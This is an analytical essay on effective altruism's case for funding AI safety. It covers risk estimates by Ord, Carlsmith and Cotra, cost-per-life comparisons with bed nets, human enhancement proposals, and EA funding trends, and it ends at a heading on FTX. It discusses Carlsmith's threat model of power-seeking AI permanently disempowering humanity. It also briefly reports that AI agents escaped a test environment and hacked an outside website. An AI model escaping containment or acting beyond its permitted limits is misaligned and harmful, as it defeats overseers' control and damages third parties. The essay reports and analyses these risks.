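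Greaves and MacAskill begin their estimate of the number of future people with a modest scenario. If humanity lasts another million years, as a typical mammal species might, and 10 billion people live in each century, there will be 10^14 future people. Settling the solar system could raise this to 10^27, and filling the Milky Way with digital minds could raise it to 10^45. The largest scenarios dominate any average, because even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected people. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate, and also work with 10^18 and 10^14 for readers who doubt the scenarios involving space settlement and digital minds.

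AI matters to this future because it could produce what they call a persistent state, a condition the world tends to stay in once it gets there. Extinction is the obvious example, but AI could also ruin the long-run future without killing everyone. A world run by a superintelligence might persist because software can copy itself and doesn't grow old. A dictator could also hand power to a machine that shared the dictator's goals, and it might enforce them for as long as civilisation lasted.

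### Ord's one in ten

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gave his best guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He put it at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war. His total for all risks was 1 in 6. He reached the AI figure roughly by combining an even chance that AGI would arrive this century with a 1 in 5 chance that its arrival would end in catastrophe. He called AI the most speculative of the major risks in the book.

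In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of his risk estimates had moved far, though language models had changed the problem. The leading systems of 2019 were game-playing agents that had no information about human values, whereas language models were trained on vast amounts of human writing and weren't inherently agents. But the largest companies on Earth were now racing to build them. In the November 2025 podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he thought that developers had lost some of the safety advantage of language models by using reinforcement learning, which made the models behave like agents again. He considered AI the greatest risk of the decade, but gave no new figure. His earlier reasoning suggests a higher risk, close to 20%, if AGI is now almost certain to arrive this century and still has a 1 in 5 chance of causing catastrophe.

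### Cotra's timelines

Open Philanthropy set up a team to examine the beliefs behind its AI funding. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists the team's hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the team in 2019 and later led it, recalls that the team wanted to publish the equivalent of GiveWell's reports on bed nets, so that people who didn't trust the staff could check the reasoning.

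His colleague Ajeya Cotra addressed "AI soon" in a 2020 draft report. She estimated how much computation the human brain does, and from this how much it would take to train a neural network that could transform the economy. Her training estimates ranged from what one brain computes before adulthood to what all animals' nervous systems computed over the whole of evolution. She then projected when somebody could afford the training, as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and companies spent more. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to around 2040.

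Cotra has repeatedly had to revise her forecasts toward faster progress. In early 2026, by then at METR, she conceded that predictions she had made a month earlier underestimated software agents, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. The doubling time for agent capabilities had averaged 212 days between 2019 and 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo also moved his median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) are slightly earlier again. An automated coder is a narrower milestone than Cotra's, but plans built around 2050 were probably too slow.

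Earlier dates for advanced AI make it more urgent than slower problems but leave less time for research to work, so they don't simply strengthen the case for spending.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument for this risk into six claims about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true.

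| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
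| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith called this estimate highly unstable. It ranged from about 1% with his low-end inputs to about 40% with his high-end ones. A long chain of claims can also make an estimate too low if people are reluctant to give any claim a probability near 100%, because each extra claim then lowers the result. But most of the people he discussed these issues with were already worried, and he knew that this could bias him upwards.

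Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% in May 2022. In November 2025, as he left for Anthropic, he wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. Companies now sell AI agents as fast as they can build them, so his claim about incentives is hardly in doubt, and his claim about feasibility is close to settled. Setting the probabilities of those two claims to 100% and leaving his other probabilities unchanged gives an overall estimate of 10%.

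The other four remain open. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This is some evidence that developers struggle to build systems that stay within limits. But Carlsmith had expected warnings of this kind, and hoped people would respond to them before anything did a trillion dollars of damage.

### From dollars to lives

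Greaves and MacAskill used a much lower probability than Ord or Carlsmith. They took a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, which they considered highly conservative, and estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They said openly that no hard quantitative evidence supported estimates of this kind. The calculation is short:

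1. $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.1% × 1%, or 1 in 100,000.
2. $100 is a ten-millionth of that sum, so it cuts the risk by 1 in 10^12.
3. With 10^14 future people at stake, this is worth 100 lives.

Bed nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 of a life. Greaves and MacAskill made similar estimates for other dangers:

| Expected lives per $100 | 10^14 future people | 10^18 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
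| Bed nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

AI ranks first in every column, though it also has the weakest evidence. In the first column, it is the only far-future cause that ranks above bed nets.

The next table shows how much the result depends on the number of people at stake and the effect of spending, with the risk held at 0.1%.

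| People at stake | Share of AI catastrophes prevented by $1 billion | Expected lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1% | 1 trillion |
| 10^24 | 0.001% | 1 billion |
| 10^14 | 1% | 100 |
| 10^14 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 8 billion, roughly those now alive | 1% | 0.008 |

The estimate multiplies the number of people at stake by the effect of spending on risk, so a thousandfold cut to either lowers the result equally. If 10^24 people are at stake, spending could be 40 trillion times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill assumed and still match bed nets, but if only present people are at stake, bed nets already do more good. The case for the spending therefore depends on the size of the future. However, a larger future doesn't help if the spending has no effect, and it makes the harm greater if the spending raises the risk.

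Greaves and MacAskill thought it unreasonable to be pessimistic about every estimate at once. If the future holds only 10^14 people, the risk is 0.001%, and $1 billion prevents 0.001% of catastrophes, then $100 saves a thousandth of a life, far less than the same money spent on bed nets. They acknowledged that others would dispute which numbers are reasonable. The essay *Against longtermism* went further, objecting that anyone could justify defunding any charity by adjusting the figures. This criticism is fair for the last column in the table of causes, where almost any guess about AI gives a higher value than any measured result, but less fair for the first column, where a sceptic can win the argument by defending lower numbers.

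Greaves and Tarsney later pointed out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case covers a few risks at present levels of spending. It doesn't show that the far future should determine most decisions, or that the far future would still come first after much more money had been spent on it.

### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves 1,000 times as many people in expectation, but almost certainly saves nobody. Many people think it is at least permissible to save the 1,000, which suggests that we shouldn't always maximise expected value. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

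The first of their two replies is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. Someone could be offered a series of swaps, each for a gamble that is slightly less likely to pay off but has a far larger prize. If they accept every swap, they end up with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. If they refuse one, they must hold that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a minute drop in probability.

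They also reply that the chances aren't so tiny. By their figures, spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. People guard against even smaller risks when they wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, where the risk of death is about one in a million. A single donor who gives $10,000 has only a one in ten billion chance of making the difference, and here Greaves and MacAskill are less sure. But 100,000 such donors would together give $1 billion. If each refuses because their own chance is too small, the project goes unfunded, even though all of them would want the government to fund it.

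This defence works for the probability of averting a catastrophe, but not for the larger estimates of the future's size, which can depend on small probabilities of filling the galaxy. Someone who ignores very small probabilities should use the 10^14 column, where AI still ranks first on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions.

### Not knowing what will help

Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a medieval longtermist might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, without any idea that science would matter more, and that we could be making a similar mistake. They answer that we can only act on the evidence we have, and that many unpredictable effects cancel out. Funding AI safety may change who is born in 300 years, but we have no reason to expect those people to be better or worse than those who would otherwise have lived. The intended effect, safer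 AI, doesn't cancel out in this way. They think it too pessimistic to say that the funding is no more likely to succeed than to do harm.

That is the weakest of their replies, because the result depends so heavily on the balance between help and harm. Suppose $1 billion has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. With 10^14 future people, $100 then saves two lives in expectation, still 80 times as many as the same money spent on bed nets. If the two percentages are swapped, $100 loses two lives in expectation, and nobody has evidence good enough to settle a difference of two percentage points.

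Effective altruists have disagreed about this balance. In the discussion recorded in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, one participant found it unclear whether past work on AI risk, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, for example, could have raised or lowered the risk. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that if no existing project looks good enough, donors could fund research into what would help, or save the money. But research on AI can speed AI up, and saving is less attractive if the critical years are close.

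### Thorstad's objection

Effective altruists often argue that reducing existential risk is urgent because the risk is so high. In a 2022 paper, the philosopher David Thorstad showed that a high risk can count against them. Let *v* be the value of each century that humanity survives, and *r* the risk of catastrophe in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r) / r

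Lowering the risk in this century alone by an amount *d* adds

d × v / r

Even removing this century's risk entirely, so that *d* equals *r*, adds only *v*, the value of one century, however high that risk is. If the risk is high, we can remove more of it, but another catastrophe will probably soon destroy what we saved, and these two effects cancel exactly.

If every century carried Ord's total risk of 1 in 6, saving humanity now would gain about six centuries on average. At 10 billion people per century, that is 6 × 10^10 lives, and $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.06 of a life instead of the 100 lives Greaves and MacAskill estimate. AI safety would still beat bed nets, but only by a factor of 2.4.

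The usual reply is that the risk is unusually high now and will later fall. Ord hopes humanity will reach what he calls existential security, where it has reduced the risk and built institutions that keep it low. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, humanity could expect to last 10,000 centuries, which brings the expected number of future lives back to 10^14. An aligned superintelligence might lower the risk by guarding against other dangers, and settling other planets would protect us from some of them.

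Thorstad says longtermists have to argue for this fall in risk. To get from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000, the risk must drop more than 1,600-fold and stay there. A superintelligence could conceivably protect us that well, but that's a much more specific hope than the claim that there may be many future people. His model removes most of the astronomical numbers, but the case for putting AI first still holds if the present risk is as high as Ord thinks. At 10% instead of 0.1%, the same $100 would save six lives.

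### Harms happening now

Putting AI first takes money from people who need help today. Spending $1 billion on bed nets would save about 250,000 lives. Critics likewise want work on AI to address the harms it already causes rather than a catastrophe that may never happen.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that helping people now does a great deal of good, and claim only that helping the far future does much more. They add that this doesn't justify atrocities in the name of the future, since some acts may be wrong whatever the benefits, and there is almost always a better way to get those benefits. But they measure every option against wasting the money, so a donor who gives to AI safety counts as harming nobody, even though children die whom bed nets would have saved. This is a normal way to compare donations, but it makes those deaths easy to overlook.

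Some moral theories give that loss more weight because they limit how far we may add up benefits across people. On these views, a tiny benefit to each of a trillion people needn't outweigh saving one person's life, and work on AI risk gives each future person only a tiny chance of a better life. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that such views conflict so deeply with strong longtermism that its supporters would do better to attack them than to accommodate them. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would count against duties we sometimes think people have, such as fighting in a war or voting, because one soldier or voter also makes almost no difference to any particular person. But they concede that soldiers and voters usually aren't giving up a chance to save identified lives.

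### The case from people now alive

The case for putting AI first doesn't need longtermism if the risk is high enough. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and keep the guess that spending $1 billion prevents 1% of such catastrophes.

| Chance of catastrophe | Present lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure | 80,000 | $12,500 |
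| 5%, Carlsmith's figure in 2021 | 4 million | $250 |
| 10%, Ord's figure | 8 million | $125 |
| Bed nets, for comparison | 250,000 | $4,000 |

If the risk is 0.1%, work on AI is the better choice only when future people are counted, but at 5% or more it is easily better without them. The table somewhat overstates the case for AI, because Carlsmith and Ord both included catastrophes that some or all of us would survive. To match bed nets, $1 billion spent on AI must reduce each person's risk of death by 1 in 32,000. Another participant in the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* put the break-even price at $234 billion for each percentage point of risk, or about $3,000 per life.

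As risk estimates have risen, longtermism has become less important to the practical case for funding AI safety. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's current risk estimate and cares only about people now alive has strong reason to fund this work if the money is anywhere near as effective as Greaves and MacAskill guessed. Such a person may still be less willing than a longtermist to delay AI.

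## 2014 to 2026: Enhancing people as an answer to AI

Vinge thought in 1993 that making people smarter with machines would be easier than building a pure AI. Enhancing people has turned out to be much harder, and donors who fund AI safety mostly pay unenhanced people to work on it. But some transhumanists, and some people close to effective altruism, still want people to become more capable before anyone builds superintelligence.

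Transhumanists and effective altruists have suggested three ways to enhance people in response to AI. Parents could use genetic selection or editing to have more intelligent children, adults could connect their brains to computers, and engineers could copy human brains into software, which is called whole brain emulation.

### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and the clinic has to choose which to implant. It can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or IQ. Parents who want a more intelligent child can pick the embryo with the highest score for IQ.

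Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated the gain in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They assumed that the IQs of a couple's possible children have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the general population. As the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports, picking the best of ten embryos would then add 11.5 points on average, compared with picking one at random. A simple formula gives the same result:

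gain = E × 15 × √(s/2)

*E* is how far the best of the batch is above the average, in standard deviations, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The term *s* is the share of the variation in IQ that the score can explain, halved because siblings have only half the genetic variation of the whole population. Shulman and Bostrom's figure corresponds to an *s* of 50%.

| Embryos | *E* | Gain if *s* is 50% | Gain if *s* is 14% |
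|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.9 |

Each additional embryo raises the expected best score by less because very high scores are rare. The eleventh embryo has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best so far. The 1,001st has a 1 in 1,001 chance, and any improvement is usually tiny.

Later genetic studies suggest that the last column is closer to the truth. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) found that selection using the genetic scores then available would add only about 2.5 IQ points. Scores have improved since, but the geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that there is a limit to how much they can improve. A large study of siblings found that common genetic variants explain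 about 14% of the variation in IQ within families, so even an ideal score built from them would add about 6 points with ten embryos. That is less than the average difference of 8 points between one person's results when they take an IQ test twice within a month.

Estimates from unrelated people are higher. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen used them to estimate a maximum of 9 points. But *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that a score can predict well partly by identifying people from well-off families. That doesn't help anyone choose between siblings, so companies need to test their scores within families.

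One company has apparently done this. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* reports that the company's score has an effect of about 0.36 within families. By my arithmetic, that would already give nearly 6 points from ten embryos. Aporia favours selection and the company was testing its own product, so the result needs checking. If it holds, either the score is close to the best possible or Gusev's ceiling is a little low. Enthusiasts don't expect much more from this method. *How to Make Superbabies* also gives about 6 points for ten embryos, and only 11.5 for 200.

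Few couples have ten healthy embryos to choose from. Branwen puts the median at about five, and the best one may not survive freezing or implantation. When he allowed for such losses in two groups of real patients, selecting embryos with the genetic scores available in 2016 gave a gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points.

Nobody has shown that children selected as embryos grow up to be more intelligent. There has hardly been time, since the first baby from selection on several traits was born in mid-2020. Evidence for selecting against disease is also thin. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* usually found modest differences in breast cancer risk between embryos, and it doesn't support using polygenic scores on their own in everyday care.

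### Larger genetic changes

Shulman and Bostrom expected selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought that iterated embryo selection could do far more. It has four steps:

1. Select the embryos with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
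4. Repeat until large changes have built up.

If every round added 6 points, ten rounds would add 60. Later rounds would probably add less as the useful variation ran out, but the total could still be far larger than from a single round. The children might not be closely related to the couple who raised them, because laboratories would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers in Japan did this with mice in 2016, turning skin cells into eggs that produced healthy, fertile animals, as de Araujo (2020) recounts in *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement*. For humans, the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Iterated embryo selection* has cited median forecasts of 2033 and 2036 for the first birth from such cells. Iterated selection would need the whole cycle to work reliably many times.

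Gene editing sounds more direct but is poorly suited to intelligence. Branwen estimates that a typical variant adds about 0.2 IQ points, and that clinics might safely make about five edits. Most variants in a polygenic score are also only neighbours of the ones that matter. A neighbour is good enough for predicting a trait, but editing it does nothing. If only one in ten is the real cause, five edits add

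5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 points

Even if researchers knew every cause, five edits would add only one point. In 2019 a laboratory made about 2,600 repeated edits in a single cell, so the limit on the number of edits may not last, but this is far from safely making thousands of different edits in an embryo. Writing a whole genome from scratch would avoid the limit. Branwen thought its cost might fall to $10–30 million by around 2035, and that safe use in an embryo could take decades.

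### Smarter researchers during a halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest using the time gained to produce more capable alignment researchers.

They think alignment is solvable, but not by people who so often believe they have a solution when they don't. Alchemists were wrong to think they were close to making gold, and chemistry still developed, but a mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone. They don't expect AI to solve the problem for us, because an AI clever enough to do it would be dangerous and we couldn't check its answer. Enhanced humans would come "pre-aligned", with much the same emotions and social motives as the rest of us. People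 a step or two smarter than Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to notice their own rationalisations and stop being overconfident.

That last hope is the weakest part of the proposal. Isaac Newton, one of the most intelligent people who ever lived, spent years on alchemy. A very high IQ makes it easier to find good arguments, including for false claims. Yudkowsky and Soares want better judgement as well as more intelligence, and no polygenic score has been shown to select for better judgement. They admit the plan may not work and recommend it as one of several options worth funding.

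*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a more demanding target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level we would expect one person in a trillion to reach. Simple embryo selection adds about 0.4 of a standard deviation, or 6 IQ points, which would still make a difference at the top of the range. If a million children each gained 6 points and otherwise varied as everyone does, about 160 of them would have an IQ above 160, instead of 32. If one in 20 of these chose to work on alignment, the field would have eight such people instead of one or two. That would be useful, but the plan needs far more, so it depends on iterated selection or something equally powerful.

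*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) offers a more general argument, based on what Bostrom called the reversal test. Making people less intelligent presumably wouldn't reduce existential risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if our present level were exactly the safest one, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. The first step isn't obvious to me, because people with less scientific ability would take longer to invent nuclear weapons or superintelligence. Some of the enhanced people would also work for AI companies. The argument is more convincing during a halt in AI development, when extra ability can't so easily go into building more powerful AI.

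### How long the halt would have to last

A child from an embryo selected in 2026 would be born in 2027 and could begin research in 2050, at 23. Yudkowsky and Soares think that enhanced researchers might need "years or decades" to solve alignment. The table uses 20 years for this work and an optimistic date of 2040 for the first births from iterated selection.

| | Born | Begin research | Finish |
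|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection now | 2027 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Iterated selection | 2040 | 2063 | 2083 |

Current forecasts put advanced AI much sooner. A child born in 2027 would be about one when Kokotajlo expects an automated coder, and three at Patel's date for AI that matches the best experts in every field. Even in 2040, Erdil's median for full automation, the child would be 13. Without a halt to AI development, the genetic route is almost certainly too slow. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it can't run alongside an AI race. A treatment that worked on adults would save two decades, but no existing treatment comes close to the gains they want.

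The plan depends at least as much on diplomacy as on genetics, because a halt also has to hold for the whole period. If it had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 48% chance of lasting the 24 years to 2050 and a 26% chance of lasting to 2070. At 1% a year, the chances would be 79% and 64%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that the two authors seem to want superintelligence eventually, after "some presumably very long delay". He puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which comes to about 1.5 billion by 2050 and 2.7 billion by 2070. An aligned superintelligence might have prevented many of these deaths, though ordinary medicine will presumably prevent some too. The delay is still worth it for someone who thinks superintelligence built now would almost certainly kill everyone, but someone who puts the risk at 10% would be accepting a very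 large number of deaths for a plan that may fail.

### Joining brains to computers

Brain-computer interfaces would work on adults, so there would be no wait for children to grow up. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016, partly to help people keep up with AI. Its implant uses fine electrodes to record activity in the part of the brain that controls movement. Software learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements, and the user can then move a cursor by thinking about moving it. The first patient received an implant in January 2024, and 12 people had one by September 2025. The implant is very valuable to someone who is paralysed, but it mostly restores abilities that other people already have. No company has shown that an implant makes a healthy person think better.

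OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2017 that humans could serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. He co-founded Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with OpenAI among its investors. The company aims to communicate with neurons using molecules and ultrasound, without putting electrodes into brain tissue. That might make an interface safe enough for healthy people, but the research is at an early stage.

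Yudkowsky and Soares support this research but don't think it can keep people competitive with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare the attempt to trying to beat the Model T with cyborg horses built with 1908 technology. Screens already put information into our brains quickly. To do much better than a screen, an implant would have to write knowledge in the form the brain uses to store it, and nobody knows that form. If scientists began to decode it, AI developers might use the discovery before doctors could.

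Merging with a person would also slow an AI down. If an AI works 10,000 times faster than a human, but 1% of each task has to pass through a human brain at normal speed, the pair can work only about 99 times faster than a person alone. A company that removed the human would gain another factor of about 100. Supporters of merging can reply that the human's values and judgement are worth the loss of speed. They may well be, but a competitor would still have a strong incentive to leave the human out, so merging doesn't remove the need for rules that everyone follows.

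In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) welcomes technologies that improve human life, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, but opposes the goal of turning people into what they call digital posthumans. Torres expects the rich to keep the digital afterlife for themselves. Torres also argues that merging has already begun in a less obvious way, as people hand their thinking, friendships and jobs over to AI and get used to a world run by machines. When Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write a whole assignment, two-thirds raised their hands.

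That show of hands is weak evidence, because a few well-known offenders could account for all of it. Someone can also rely on a chatbot without wanting to become software. But dependence is a worry even without mind uploading, because a student who never learns to build an argument has become less capable, the opposite of enhanced. Torres is also right to ask who would own the computers, since a person who existed only as software would depend on the owner for every moment of their life.

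### Copying the brain

To emulate a brain, scientists would preserve it, scan it in enough detail to trace every neuron and connection, work out how each part behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also doesn't fully show how signals pass through the connections, or how those connections change as the animal learns. Torres reports that Altman has signed up with Nectome to have his brain uploaded after he dies, but no company can upload a brain yet.

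If emulation worked, it would solve the problem of timing, because a laboratory could copy an excellent alignment researcher a thousand times and run the copies at high speed. Bostrom discussed whether emulation should come before AI in his 2014 book, and *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to the book, sets out his reasons for and against. Emulations might inherit human values, and we understand human minds better than artificial ones. But humans are often not very nice, and a copy accurate enough to do a job might not be accurate enough to preserve the original person's conscience. Partial knowledge of the brain could also help companies build AI that uses some of the brain's methods but lacks human values.

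Emulation would also mean facing two dangerous transitions, because superintelligent AI would probably still follow. Suppose, for illustration, that the move to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that having emulations cuts this to 12%. Emulation would then make us safer overall only if its own arrival carried a risk below about 9%. Bostrom thought emulation probably reduced the danger of the first transition, but wasn't sure it reduced the total danger once the second was included. I think the question is now mostly academic, since AI is so far ahead.

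### Unequal access and pressure on parents

De Araujo imagines two people with an IQ of 145, one who grew from an edited embryo and one from a selected embryo. Both can pursue careers that are closed to most people, and neither did anything to deserve that advantage. The philosopher John Rawls held that people should benefit from their natural talents only on terms that also benefit the worst off. On that view, a government could allow enhancement if it made access fair or spread the gains. Rawls also thought that people choosing fair rules would want the best genetic endowment for their descendants, so his theory doesn't simply favour a ban.

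A small group of enhanced alignment researchers could pass Rawls's test easily, since everyone benefits if they prevent a catastrophe. The greater worry is that they might misuse their power. Vinge feared that amplified people would become a sinister elite, and these researchers would be designing a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is possible, so they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and put them in an institution with good incentives. These precautions are sensible, but we don't know how to build such an institution reliably even for ordinary people.

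Parents could be coerced into enhancing their children even without a law. If most children in a school had enhanced memories, parents who would rather spend their savings on education might feel they had no choice. Public funding would ease the financial pressure but could add to the social pressure. Defenders of enhancement can answer that parents already feel pushed into tutoring and expensive neighbourhoods, and that a ban would also override parents' wishes. A decent policy would at least protect those who refuse. There is currently little demand for enhancement. Surveys cited in the forum's entry found that between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, though approval of IVF rose sharply after the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

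The children can't consent either. De Araujo points out that someone whose dyslexia resulted from a botched edit could blame their parents or the clinic, whereas a child with dyslexia who was selected as an embryo would otherwise never have existed. This makes selection easier to defend than editing, but I doubt it answers the worry about a child created to save the world. That child might prefer to be a musician, and a plan that respected this would need many more children than it had jobs to fill.

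Human enhancement also has a historical connection to eugenics. Torres criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares on these grounds in the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*.

### Enhancement and life extension as charity

Effective altruists have discussed genetic enhancement for years without making it a major cause. Their forum has an entry on iterated embryo selection, and in an essay posted there, Ryan Beck called embryo selection the most promising way to offer parents a 10-point gain in their children's IQ by 2050. 80,000 Hours ranks improving individual cognition below its top priorities.

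Their usual tests help explain why. Parents receive much of the benefit of embryo selection and can often pay for it themselves. In 2016 Branwen estimated that the average value of selection to a couple already using IVF ranged from a loss of $358 to a gain of $6,230, depending on what an IQ point is worth. A donor would probably do more good by funding the basic research on eggs and sperm, which no single couple would pay for. But the benefits of that research would arrive after 2050, and donors who expect superintelligence in the 2030s have little reason to wait for them.

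Life extension looks better in a rough calculation. If ageing kills about 100,000 people a day, a treatment that stopped those deaths would save 100,000 lives for each day sooner it arrived. Saving that many people with bed nets, at $4,000 a life, would cost $400 million. A donor who gave $1 million to research on ageing would therefore need to bring the treatment forward by only 3.6 minutes to match bed nets. But nobody can measure whether a donation would do that, or be sure that such a treatment is possible, so the estimate has the same weakness as the one for AI safety.

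Expecting superintelligence soon also weakens the case for funding ageing research now, because an aligned superintelligence might do decades of that work very quickly. A long halt would strengthen the case, so people who want to stop AI until 2050 or later have a particular reason to fund this research, which could save some of those who would otherwise die during the halt.

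## 2022 to 2026: Effective altruists' money and careers in the AI industry

Few effective altruists put money into efforts to extend life or have more intelligent children. Those who expected superintelligence soon mostly funded work on AI risk or worked in AI, sometimes at the companies building it. By November 2026, the founders and staff of one such company, Anthropic, had promised to give away many times what the movement's largest funder had spent since 2014.

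### Where the money went

Nobody keeps complete accounts for effective altruism, so every total depends on which funders it includes. *Historical EA funding data* counted $2.6 billion in public grants from 2012 to 2022. The table compares figures from that count with a rough count for 2019. The last row comes from a reader of the 2025 update to *Historical EA funding data*.

| | Global health | Long-term risks, including AI | Animal welfare |
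|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending, 2019 | 44% | 28% | 13% |
| Share of grants, 2012–2022 | 63% | not given | not given |
| Share of grants, 2022 (forecast) | not given | not given | 5% |
| Change in grants, 2022 to 2024, after inflation | −9% | −13% | −23% |

The rows cover different funders, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The update at first concluded that total spending had fallen steadily since 2022. Its author withdrew that conclusion after readers pointed out that the data left out some funders, as well as grants that Open Philanthropy hadn't yet published.

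The column for long-term risks also hides a shift towards AI. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI rose while its spending on other long-term risks stayed about level. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's total for alignment research, which excludes AI policy work, at $336 million. That is only about 4% of the $8 billion or more that Open Philanthropy has directed to all causes since 2014, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Even with policy work included, AI became the movement's leading concern without taking most of its money, partly because a bed net charity can use another $100 million much faster than a small research field can.

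### What members wanted

The regular EA Survey asks effective altruists how much priority each cause should get. *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* (Rethink Charity) and *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) cover most of the history of their answers.

| Survey | Highest-rated causes, in order |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Global poverty, well ahead of the rest |
| 2019 | Global poverty, research on which causes to prioritise, AI risk |
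| 2022 | Global poverty, AI risk, biosecurity |
| 2024 | AI risk and global poverty (level), biosecurity, animal welfare |

In 2024, 35% of respondents called AI a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. The results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In 2019, global poverty was the most popular single cause, but when members had to choose one broad area, the largest share, 41%, chose the long-term future.

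Members who are more involved care more about AI. In 2024, highly engaged members would have given 39% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 30% to helping people in the near term, while less engaged members would have given 30% and 46%. People may come to accept the arguments about AI as they spend time in the movement, or those who don't accept them may lose interest. The 2019 survey offers evidence for the first explanation, since 42% of respondents had changed cause after joining, most of them away from global poverty. Surveys of members don't include people who left, so they can't show how many lost interest.

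Effective altruists' agreement with longtermism fell very slightly between 2022 and 2024, while their support for work on AI rose. This is what we would expect if more of them were worried about AI for the sake of people alive today. But many of them still care about longtermism, since members who rated work on AI highly also wanted to give much more to longtermist causes.

### The collapse of FTX

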